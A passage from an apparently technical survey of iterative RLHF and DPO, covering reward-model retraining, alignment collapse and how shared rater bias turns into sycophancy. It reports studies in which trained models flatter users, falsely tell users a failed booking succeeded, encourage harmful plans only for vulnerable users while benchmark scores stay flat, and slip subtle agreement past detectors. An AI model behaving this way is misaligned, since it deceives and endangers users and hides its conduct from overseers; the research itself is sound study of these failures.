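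With reward models of 70 million parameters, Wolf and colleagues found little difference between any of these methods and using the newest model alone, and none matched pooling the comparisons. This is perhaps unsurprising, because an old reward model contains only information from the old comparisons, which the developers still have. Combining models helped more at 160 million parameters. The ensemble and worst-case optimisation improved the most, and by the fourth round they came close to pooling. Both require running four reward models on every answer during policy training.

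In ordinary repeated training, the policy treats the current reward model as fixed, although the policy's own answers will become training data for the next one. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a policy that took this into account would maximise the current reward plus a second term for each answer's effect on the next reward model. That term lowers the value of answers that the current reward model overrates, since new labels would expose them. Ordinary training omits this term, so the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, and the resulting feedback can reinforce them. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse.

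The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model, and simpler versions require the true reward. The team's practical version estimates it from two successive reward models. In its simplest form, the policy is trained on

new score + γ × (new score − old score)

where γ sets the strength of the correction. If retraining lowered an answer's score from 3 to 2, the reward model had probably been overrating it, and the correction lowers the score further. With γ at 0.5, it becomes 1.5. If retraining raised the score from 1 to 2, the corrected score is 2.5.

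The team tested a version of this for comparisons on a language model with 1 billion parameters, across 500 small updates. In each update, the policy wrote eight answers and learned from the one with the highest corrected score. Another language model then judged answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The corrected policy beat ordinary training on 242 questions, lost on 201 and tied on 374. Its win rate was 54.6% excluding ties, or 52.5% counting each tie as half a win. A version that consulted the simulated rater about each candidate answer won 63.2% excluding ties, but real raters could not judge every candidate.

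Collapse is also not inevitable. In simulations with small networks, it was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. A larger reward model substantially improved ordinary training without any correction, which agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding about size. In the language-model test, only the reward model's final layer was trained, which limited how far training could correct the model's errors.

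### Which policy to start from

Restarting from the base policy discards all earlier policy training, though the lessons from earlier feedback survive in the pooled comparisons. Continuing from the latest policy keeps that training, along with any faults. Linear interpolation is a compromise that mixes the parameters of two policies:

next start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × latest policy

Each round starts from the base policy when η is 0 and from the latest policy when η is 1. When η is 0.5, the second round starts halfway between the base policy and the first round's result.

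Wolf and colleagues found that restarting the policy each round was the most reliable option. Restarted policies improved in every round. Policies trained on the same mix of comparisons, but continued from the latest version, overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Interpolated policies improved steadily on average, and did much better with the larger reward model, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Neither alternative caught up with restarting within four rounds, though the team suspects that interpolation might eventually, because restarting limits how far any policy can develop.

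A damaged policy is hard to repair because it rarely produces the alternatives that would reveal the damage. Suppose 99% of its answers share the same fault. Two random answers will both have the fault 98% of the time, so only about 20 of 1,000 comparisons will pair a faulty answer with a sound one. Even if the new reward model learns to prefer sound answers from those 20, reinforcement learning can strengthen only the answers that the policy samples, and just 1% of them are sound. Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that errors become difficult to correct with feedback once a policy stops generating diverse alternatives. Restarting from the base policy restores those alternatives.

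The starting point can also change what the KL penalty measures. Developers who continue from the latest policy often measure the KL from that policy too, so the penalty resets to zero at the start of each round. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely under the base policy, and one has a reward 0.1 points higher. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. If the base policy remains the reference, the optimum is still 73% after four rounds. If each round's result becomes the next reference, the share rises to 88%, 95% and 98% over the next three rounds, without any new information about the answers. Four such rounds have the same effect as one round with β a quarter as large.

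In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed this feedback loop for identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO, and found similar behaviour in DPO itself. When raters' preferences form a clear ranking, large updates combined with comparisons drawn mainly from the current policy can make the policy give almost the same answer every time. The paper also identifies settings that guarantee stability.

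Wolf and colleagues' results depend on a rater without the fatigue, disagreements or changes of mind found among human raters. It also can't be misled, because its score counts as the truth. These conditions favour pooling because old labels stay valid, whereas the preferences of a live product's users can shift. They also make each new batch as reliable as the last, but new comparisons could be less reliable than old ones if the latest policy had learned to persuade its raters. The models were also tiny by current standards, and merging and interpolation both improved when the reward model doubled in size. The warning about continuing from a damaged policy probably applies more widely than the exact ranking of methods, because it follows from what the policy can no longer produce.

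### Iterated DPO, round by round

DPO has no separate reward model to carry forward, but developers can still repeat it. In the common form of iterated DPO, they train a reward model once on the original human comparisons. The policy then generates several answers to each new prompt, the reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the policy on that pair. The updated policy generates the next set of answers. These rounds update the policy without new human feedback.

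Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ran three such rounds with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers per prompt for a different third of the prompts. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the original labels and judged the results. The researchers repeated the experiment with 30% and 45% of the original labels flipped at random. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over comparisons with the starting model's answers and with the dataset's preferred answers. DP3O is the researchers' own method.

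| Training | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated DPO, round 1 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 19.3 |
| Iterated DPO, round 2 | 61.8 | 44.2 | 12.8 |
| Iterated DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |
| Ordinary DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |

Each round improved the policy when the labels were clean, and after the third round it performed much better than a policy trained with ordinary DPO. When 45% of the labels were flipped, each round made the policy worse, and after the third it beat the initial model in only 17% of comparisons.

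By the earlier formula, a 45% flip rate means developers need 100 times as many labels to learn the same amount, so the reward model had learned little except noise. Picking the answers it scores highest and lowest out of eight then selects the ones it is most wrong about. Training also treats each of the reward model's preferences as certain, however close the scores were. New human labels could have interrupted this process, but the method collects none.

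Answers can get longer as win rate rises. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for one round on its own answers, which a reward model had scored. DPO lengthened the average answer by 4%, while SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy, lengthened it by 40%. SimPO raised the win rate from 15% to 33%, or 29% after correcting for length, but the model's score on a separate conversation test fell. If three successive rounds each added 40%, answers would be 2.7 times as long. However, SimPO shortened the answers of a less developed version of the same model by about a fifth. The researchers had also settled ties in favour of shorter answers, a simple precaution that developers can apply in every round.

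### Matching repeated training with fixed data

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, iterated DPO and ordinary DPO started from the same gold-model labels, so the advantage of iteration can't have come from extra information about the gold model's preferences. Earlier researchers mostly attributed the advantage to training the policy on its own answers. Zhang and colleagues agree that this explains part of it, but argue that the separate reward model also contributes. That model predicted the gold model's preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, although both were trained on the same comparisons.

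A separate reward model is harder to overfit than DPO's implicit reward. It adds a single output to the language model, while DPO's implicit reward depends on the probability of every word-piece in the answer. In an experiment with randomly flipped preference labels, DPO could memorise them all, but the separate reward model's accuracy stayed at chance. Because it can't memorise noise, the separate model has to rely on patterns that hold across many comparisons.

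DP3O, short for distilled preference probability policy optimisation, uses this without generating any new answers. It trains a reward model on the original comparisons, then runs DPO on those same comparisons with softer targets. For each recorded choice, the target probability is

α + (1 − α) × (the reward model's probability for that choice)

where α sets how far to trust the recorded label. If the reward model gives the choice a 60% probability and α is 0.25, the target is 70%. Training then stops pushing once the policy's implicit reward also implies 70%, and pushes back if it implies more. Ordinary DPO, with a target of 100%, would keep pushing.

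With clean labels, DP3O recovered about half of iterated DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO. It took 1.55 hours, compared with 2.67 for iterated DPO and 0.92 for ordinary DPO. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it performed about as well as iterated DPO in roughly half the time. It was also the best method at both levels of label noise, because an uncertain reward model produces more moderate targets. It can't learn about answers absent from the original comparisons, so it can replace repeated optimisation but not new feedback.

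### What theory guarantees for online learning

Some online methods combine the reward update and the policy update into a single step, repeated after every new comparison. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO). The current policy writes two answers to a prompt, a rater picks one, and the system adds this comparison to all the earlier ones. The system then minimises the ordinary DPO loss on the whole collection, plus a term that lowers the probability of answers typical of a fixed comparison policy. This term encourages the policy to explore without requiring the system to calculate how uncertain it is.

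The guarantee concerns regret, which is the total shortfall over T comparisons between the best possible policy and the policies that the system actually used. Each policy's value is its average true reward minus the KL penalty. Leaving out logarithms and constant factors, the regret is with high probability at most

e^(2R + R/β) × √(κ × d × T)

where d is the number of features that determine the reward, R limits how strongly they can affect it, and κ measures how far the comparison policy departs from the reference policy. Because total regret grows with the square root of T, the average shortfall per comparison shrinks. With four times as many comparisons, the bound on the average halves.

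If R is 1 and β is 0.1, the first factor is e^12, or about 163,000. Even with a single feature and κ at its minimum of 1, the bound on the average shortfall would stay above 1 point until about 26 billion comparisons. The result shows that learning eventually succeeds, but developers can't use it to decide how many rounds to run. Li and Yan's sampling rule, which draws one answer from the current policy and one from the previous policy, avoids this exponential factor. Its regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or roughly T^0.52 when β is 0.1, although the proof covers only a simple setting with a limited list of answers.

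VPO's guarantee also assumes that all raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with one true reward that never changes and is a weighted sum of known features. The model already accounts for ordinary mistakes on close calls. But the assumption fails if a rater lies or changes standards between rounds, or if raters have different goals.

Raters' choices can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly even when all the raters share a bias, such as adding 1.5 points to the longer answer in the earlier example. The theorem then guarantees progress towards the policy that the biased raters like best.

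Disagreement among raters can even prevent the policy from settling. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No single reward can represent this cycle. If the policy mostly gives A, new comparisons favour C, and once it mostly gives C, they favour B. Chen, He and colleagues proved that such preferences can keep the policy oscillating indefinitely when updates are large and the comparisons come mainly from the current policy.

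Wolf and colleagues considered a different goal, a reward model that stays the same when developers optimise a policy against it and then retrain it on that policy's answers. A known theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a model only if a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the policy. RLHF generally violates that condition. In their experiment, β was 0.0001. At that value, moving one answer from 0.001 points behind another to 0.001 points ahead would raise its probability under the ideal policy from almost zero to 99.995%. More rounds therefore don't guarantee a stable result, even when the rater is perfectly consistent.

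### Choosing an update method

| Decision | Option | Main cost or risk | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Pool all rounds | Training sets grow, and old errors fade slowly | The usual choice while raters' standards stay stable |
| Comparisons | Sample equally from all rounds | Leaves out labels already paid for | Computing for reward-model training is limited |
| Comparisons | Use the latest round only | Less data | Earlier labels are outdated or corrupted |
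| Comparisons | Reweight old comparisons | Unstable once the policy has moved far | New labels are unavailable and the policy has moved little |
| Reward model | Use the newest only | Depends on one model | The reward model is small and trained on pooled data |
| Reward model | Take the average or lowest score | Runs every model on every answer | Reward models are larger and computing is available |
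| Reward model | Average the parameters | Little gain in small tests | Running several models costs too much |
| Starting policy | Restart from the base policy | Discards earlier policy training | The usual choice, and essential after overoptimisation |
| Starting policy | Interpolate | Keeps part of any earlier damage | The reward model is strong and the last policy is sound |
| Starting policy | Continue from the latest | Faults and narrow outputs carry over | Updates are small and independent tests show no damage |
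| DPO | Iterate with a fixed reward model | Amplifies that model's errors | Labels are reliable |
| DPO | Use DP3O on fixed data | Can't explore new answers | Labels are noisy or computing is limited |

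## How biased feedback becomes sycophancy

Sycophancy is the best-studied example of how a bias that raters share can reach the policy. If a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does, a sycophantic model agrees.

If raters choose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and the policy can then learn to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the conditions under which each step happens.

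### Whether raters prefer agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the first detailed evidence that raters reward agreement. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 of Bai and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then used a simple statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer the more truthful answer.

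The team then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each endorsing answer from 4,096 candidates for its high reward.

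Later evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker and varies more across datasets. Users are often right, so a rater who chooses an agreeing answer may be choosing the correct one. The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore recorded whether each user's claim was valid. In Bai and colleagues' data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

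Raters often preferred the more agreeable answer when agreement was appropriate, but in some datasets they also preferred it when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. For those claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Bai and colleagues' data. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so those raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even sound judgments could mislead a reward model. If most claims in the data are valid, the model may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims.

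### From comparisons to a reward gap

For a given prompt, the reward gap is the average reward for answers that agree with the user's false belief, minus the average reward for answers that correct it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the difference between their rewards. Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing answer and one correcting answer. They prove that the result is the reward gap:

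reward gap = average over mixed pairs of log(P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins))

If raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every pair of one agreeing answer and one correction, agreeing answers score 0.41 points higher than corrections. Other pairs can't create this gap. Comparing two agreeing answers moves their scores apart, but doesn't move agreeing answers as a group relative to corrections.

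Even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, the gap may not be positive, because the formula averages log-odds rather than win rates. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth endorses something obviously dangerous and wins only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of mixed comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so agreeing answers score slightly lower on average. This can happen with any majority below 100%.

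The formula also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes raters' choices exactly. If it doesn't, a positive average on the right-hand side guarantees a positive gap only if it exceeds a margin for the reward model's errors. Suppose all the probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average. The average log-odds then have to exceed 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.22 to guarantee a positive gap. The average would be 0.22 if raters chose the agreeing response about 55.5% of the time in every mixed pair.

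### From the reward gap to the policy

Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for an answer that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for any one prompt, the optimal policy under the KL penalty changes the probability of agreement by

Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

where r is the reward, and the covariance and the average are both taken over the base policy's answers. The term e^(r/β) is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability before rescaling. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers have larger factors, on average, than correcting ones. Agreement increases in exactly those cases. The theorem also covers other traits. With answer length in place of A, it gives the change in average length.

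For agreement, the formula simplifies to

new odds = old odds × (average factor for agreeing answers / average factor for correcting answers)

Suppose 30% of the base policy's answers agree with the false belief, β is 1, and every agreeing answer scores 1 point higher than every answer that corrects it. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.72, raising them from 0.43 to 1.16, so 54% of answers agree after training. If 1% of the base policy's answers agreed, the same reward would raise that to only 2.7%.

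When β is large, the policy shifts slightly toward the kind of answer with the higher average reward, but when β is small, a few extreme scores can reverse the direction. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1 point, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 10. Agreement then scores 0.9 points higher on average. With β at 10, agreement rises from 30% to about 32%. With β at 1, it falls to 0.5%, because the policy strongly favours the few corrections that score 10. In the same way, a few very high-scoring agreeing answers could increase agreement even if corrections scored better on average.

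### Tests with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how common reward gaps are using factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's earlier one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers.

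The reward gap was positive on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, so the reward models scored correction higher on most prompts. Positive gaps were slightly more common when the user challenged an earlier answer, and about equally common for all three reward models. The estimate is uncertain because the two sets of instructions also produced responses in different styles, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. A reward model that gave higher scores to an encouraging tone would show a positive gap even if agreement had no effect on its scores.

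They then tested whether the gap predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. A separate model, given no special instructions, wrote N answers to each prompt, and the system kept the one with the highest reward. When N is 16, an answer that outscores 90% of the model's answers becomes about 3.3 times as likely, and average answers are almost never kept. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one.

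This could explain why some kinds of sycophancy rose and others fell when Sharma and colleagues optimised against Claude 2's reward model. The experiment shows that optimisation amplifies whatever leaning a reward model has, but not that human raters caused the leaning, because the researchers did not analyse the comparisons used to train these reward models.

### How agreement compounds over rounds

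To illustrate the formula over several rounds, suppose 30% of answers agree with a false belief at first, and each round multiplies the odds of agreement in its starting policy by e. If each round starts from the previous round's policy and measures the KL from it, agreement rises to 54%, then 76%, then 90%. If each round restarts from the base policy with the same reward, agreement is 54% every time.

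A low starting rate only delays the rise. If 1% of answers agree at first and each round continues from the last, agreement reaches 2.7% after one round, 7% after two, and 36% after four. A test after the first round might not cause much concern.

Sycophancy, like other faults in a policy, becomes harder to correct as it spreads. Pairs in which only one answer agrees with the user make up 42% of random pairs when 30% of answers agree, but only 18% when 90% do.

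Restarting limits the damage only while the reward gap stays the same. If raters came to believe the model's wrong answers, the gap could widen each round. With a gap of 2 points, even a policy restarted from the base would agree 76% of the time.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. For each prompt, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

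λ = β × log(average factor for agreeing answers / average factor for correcting answers)

or zero if this is negative. In the illustration, λ is 1 × log(e) = 1 point. That cancels the advantage of agreement and restores the rate to 30%.

The penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy. The ranking among agreeing answers stays the same, as does the ranking among corrections, so the policy can still learn to write more clearly. But the penalty doesn't reduce the 30% agreement rate the policy had before training.

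A separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement at the base policy's level. Agreement on individual prompts can still change. With β and λ both at 1, it would rise from 30% to 54% on a prompt with a 2-point gap and fall to 14% on a prompt with no gap.

Either version needs a reliable detector of agreement. Developers have to know that the user's belief is false, and the detector has to notice agreement that is only implied, as when an answer helps to carry out a bad plan without questioning it. Suppose a fifth of the agreeing answers are too subtle for the detector. They escape the penalty, so training makes them more common. The table continues the illustration, with each round starting from the last policy:

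| Agreement after | No penalty | Perfect detector | Detector that misses subtle agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 54% | 30% | 37% |
| Round 2 | 76% | 30% | 49% |
| Round 3 | 90% | 30% | 67% |

By the third round, 83% of the agreeing answers are subtle, so developers who relied on the same detector to measure sycophancy would miss most of it.

A detector might do better by using the model's internal activations as well as its text. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed types of sycophancy. A classifier given only the text identified the type with 57.8% accuracy, but the model's activations separated the types perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) subtracted an agreement signal from the reward, which reduced sycophancy when the system selected the best of several answers. Shapira and colleagues did not test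 their own penalty in training.

### Training on users' reactions

Sycophancy can be worse when feedback comes from users, because the model may know something about the person who will judge its answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They trained it in rounds, using the ratings of each policy's replies to train the next policy with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that doesn't need preference pairs.

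Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In simulated therapy sessions, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted approval. The model also learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because they couldn't see the error and rated the reply well.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users responsive to manipulation. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving properly with everyone else.

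The covariance theorem helps explain this result because it applies to each prompt separately. Suppose the reward gap is 3 points for the vulnerable 2% of users and −3 points for the rest, and β is 1. If the prompt reveals which kind of user is writing, agreement rises from 30% to 90% for vulnerable users and falls to 2% for the others. Average agreement falls to about 4%, which would make it look as if training had nearly solved the problem.

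Williams and colleagues similarly found that scores on standard sycophancy benchmarks often didn't change after training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Mixing ordinary safety data into every round improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy sessions, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training set. Having another language model remove harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

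The simulations involved no real users and made harmful replies unusually rewarding. Real products have since provided some evidence that users' reactions can cause problems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model noticeably more sycophantic.

### Sycophancy in current models

Many assistants now receive a profile of the user or a record of earlier conversations, the kind of information that Williams and colleagues' model exploited. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how such information affected 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

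Each model answered 3,298 messages written to elicit unwarranted agreement, and another language model judged the answers. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately in 0.18% to 47.88% of their answers, and some of the Claude models were close to zero. On average, models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it.

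A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the message, raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Another person's profile had little effect, so the increase depended on the profile matching the message.

These figures are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use. The AI judge matched the majority view of human labellers on 92% of a sample, so small differences between models may not mean much. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) also point out that research on sycophancy has not examined how people perceive the answers.

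A low rate of changed answers can also hide how strongly suggestions affect a model. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) distinguish how far a suggestion moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a model's log-odds favour the right answer over a wrong one by 1. If a user's suggestion shifts them by 2 towards the wrong answer, the model switches. With an initial lead of 3, the model would keep its answer after the same shift. A larger lead also makes it harder for valid corrections to change a wrong answer.

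### Sources other than human raters

Yao and colleagues also traced sycophancy through the training of 13 open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and found that two sycophantic behaviours had different origins. Models that had only learned to predict text already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and a professor's suggestion moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. But these models mostly kept their answers when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every later version gave in to this challenge more often than the original did at the same level of certainty.

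In the families where the researchers could compare stages, this second behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the training on example answers that comes before preference training. The earlier study *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) similarly found that agreement with stereotyped statements rose from less than 40% to more than 80% over the whole of training, and that supervised fine-tuning caused most of the increase. An agreement penalty would not remove this part of the problem, because it only holds agreement at its level from the start of preference training.

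Preference training can add sycophancy even when the data contain no examples of it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained with DPO. The model abandoned correct answers under pressure 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards. Only 11 examples in the data (0.004%) had a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed sycophancy.

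The sycophancy probably came from the models that wrote the training answers. In about half the data, a large model wrote all the preferred answers and a small model wrote all the rejected ones, and the large model gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often. Training on that part alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate was 0.6%. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

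This complicates the conclusion that only mixed pairs matter. Shapira and colleagues analyse each prompt separately and let the reward take any value. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so comparisons on unrelated subjects can change how it responds to a false belief.

AI judges can also introduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter model once under criteria that emphasised the value and once under criteria that emphasised its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasised the values and 36.9% when they emphasised the opposites. The difference grew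 from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3 after 1,000, which is consistent with optimisation amplifying a reward gap. However, the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values shifted agreement in both directions.

### Whether comparisons can avoid the problem

Cheng argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) that sycophancy is unavoidable when models learn from comparisons. A rater who picks the better of two answers has to combine accuracy, tone, detail and much else into one choice. Agreement with the user correlates with perceived quality, so the reward model learns to reward agreement, and more comparisons don't remove the correlation. Cheng would rather ask raters what is wrong with an answer, because they can check each factual error or contradiction separately. Cheng presents no experiments and accepts that helpfulness,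 creativity and tone may still require preferences.

The evidence suggests that comparisons don't always produce sycophancy. On prompts where the reward gap was negative, selecting answers by reward reduced sycophancy. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response to invalid moral claims. Blank and colleagues nearly eliminated sycophantic agreement by swapping the labels on the same pairs of answers.

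Asking raters to point out errors wouldn't help if they shared the user's mistake. A rater who believes that muscle turns into fat will mark the correction as the error. Cheng also cites KTO among the successes of negative feedback, but Williams and colleagues used KTO to train a model to manipulate users. The disagreement is smaller than it looks in one respect, because an agreement penalty is itself a rule against one kind of error.

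Better-informed raters could greatly reduce sycophancy on difficult questions. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic and generated 4,096 answers to each of a set of misconceptions. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer that Claude 2's reward model ranked highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time. With a judge that always preferred truthful answers, the figure was about 25%.

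Shapira and colleagues also suggest separating the people who write prompts from the people who judge the answers. Someone who writes a prompt containing a misconception usually believes it and may therefore prefer an answer that agrees. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this idea, but it could work if separate raters are less likely to share the misconception. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time if they share the misconception and 20% of the time if they don't. If the prompt's author believes the misconception and judges the answers, the agreeing answer is chosen 80% of the time and the reward gap is 1.39. If separate raters judge them and 40% share the misconception, it is chosen 44% of the time and the gap is −0.24, so training would reduce sycophancy.

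If 60% of the separate raters share the user's mistaken belief, the answer that agrees with it wins 56% of the time, so the reward gap still favors agreement. Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers judged answers to prompts they had not written, and still sometimes chose ones that endorsed a misconception. When a belief is widespread or hard to check, raters would also need time and sources to look up the facts.

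## How raters' trust in the model changes their feedback

Raters get used to a model and form an opinion of how much they can trust it. Both can change how they judge the same answer, but most of the training methods described so far assume that raters stay the same while the policy changes.

### Praise that depends on past behaviour

People often judge an action by comparing it with what the learner did before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by having online workers train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The workers then watched three walks and rated every step from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to treats.

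The researchers scripted every walk. On the first two, the dog behaved as they had described it. On the third, it always took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. For participants who had seen a bad dog, this was an improvement, and they mildly praised the first step of the route, giving it an average of 9.8 points. Those who had seen an alright dog criticized the same step, giving it an average of −18.3, as did those who had seen a good dog, who gave it −10.8. The difference between these last two groups was not significant.

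Earlier studies had noticed that trainers gave less feedback as training went on, but fatigue could have caused that. It can't explain this result, because all three groups had watched the same number of walks. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's ratings resemble a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = Q(action) − V

Q is the total future reward expected after the action, and V is the average of Q over the actions the current policy would choose. As the policy adopts a good action, V rises towards that action's Q, and the advantage (Q minus V) shrinks to zero. Once the policy has found a better action, the old action's advantage is negative.

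When raters score answers relative to what they expect from the model, a reward model that treats those scores as absolute can rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose a policy usually gives answers worth 1 point, and raters score an occasional 2-point answer at +1. Several rounds later, the policy usually gives 3-point answers, and raters score them at 0 because they have come to expect them. The reward model then ranks the 2-point answer above the 3-point ones, and training with it makes the policy worse.

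MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of failure on a real robot with TAMER, an earlier system that learns to estimate reward from people's ratings and picks the action with the highest estimate. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and also taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. But after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward, because the one small reward had pulled the estimate for staying below the estimate for moving.

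Their own algorithm, COACH, treats each rating as an estimate of the advantage and uses it to adjust the policy directly, so any positive rating strengthens the behaviour. One of the researchers used it to teach a robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the method to deep networks. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when trainers report the advantage. They proved that a modified version converges for that kind of feedback and two others.

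Side-by-side comparisons avoid much of the problem of raters' changing expectations. If a rater judges both answers against the same expectation V, the difference between them is (Q(A) − V) − (Q(B) − V), which equals Q(A) − Q(B). A thumbs-up rates only one answer, so V does not cancel. If users give a thumbs-up whenever an answer beats their expectations, and those expectations rise as the model improves, the rate of thumbs-ups could stay flat. Even in comparisons, V cancels only if experience with the model shifts a rater's view of both answers equally. This condition fails if a rater comes to believe a persuasive wrong answer that they would once have checked.

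### Giving feedback can lower trust

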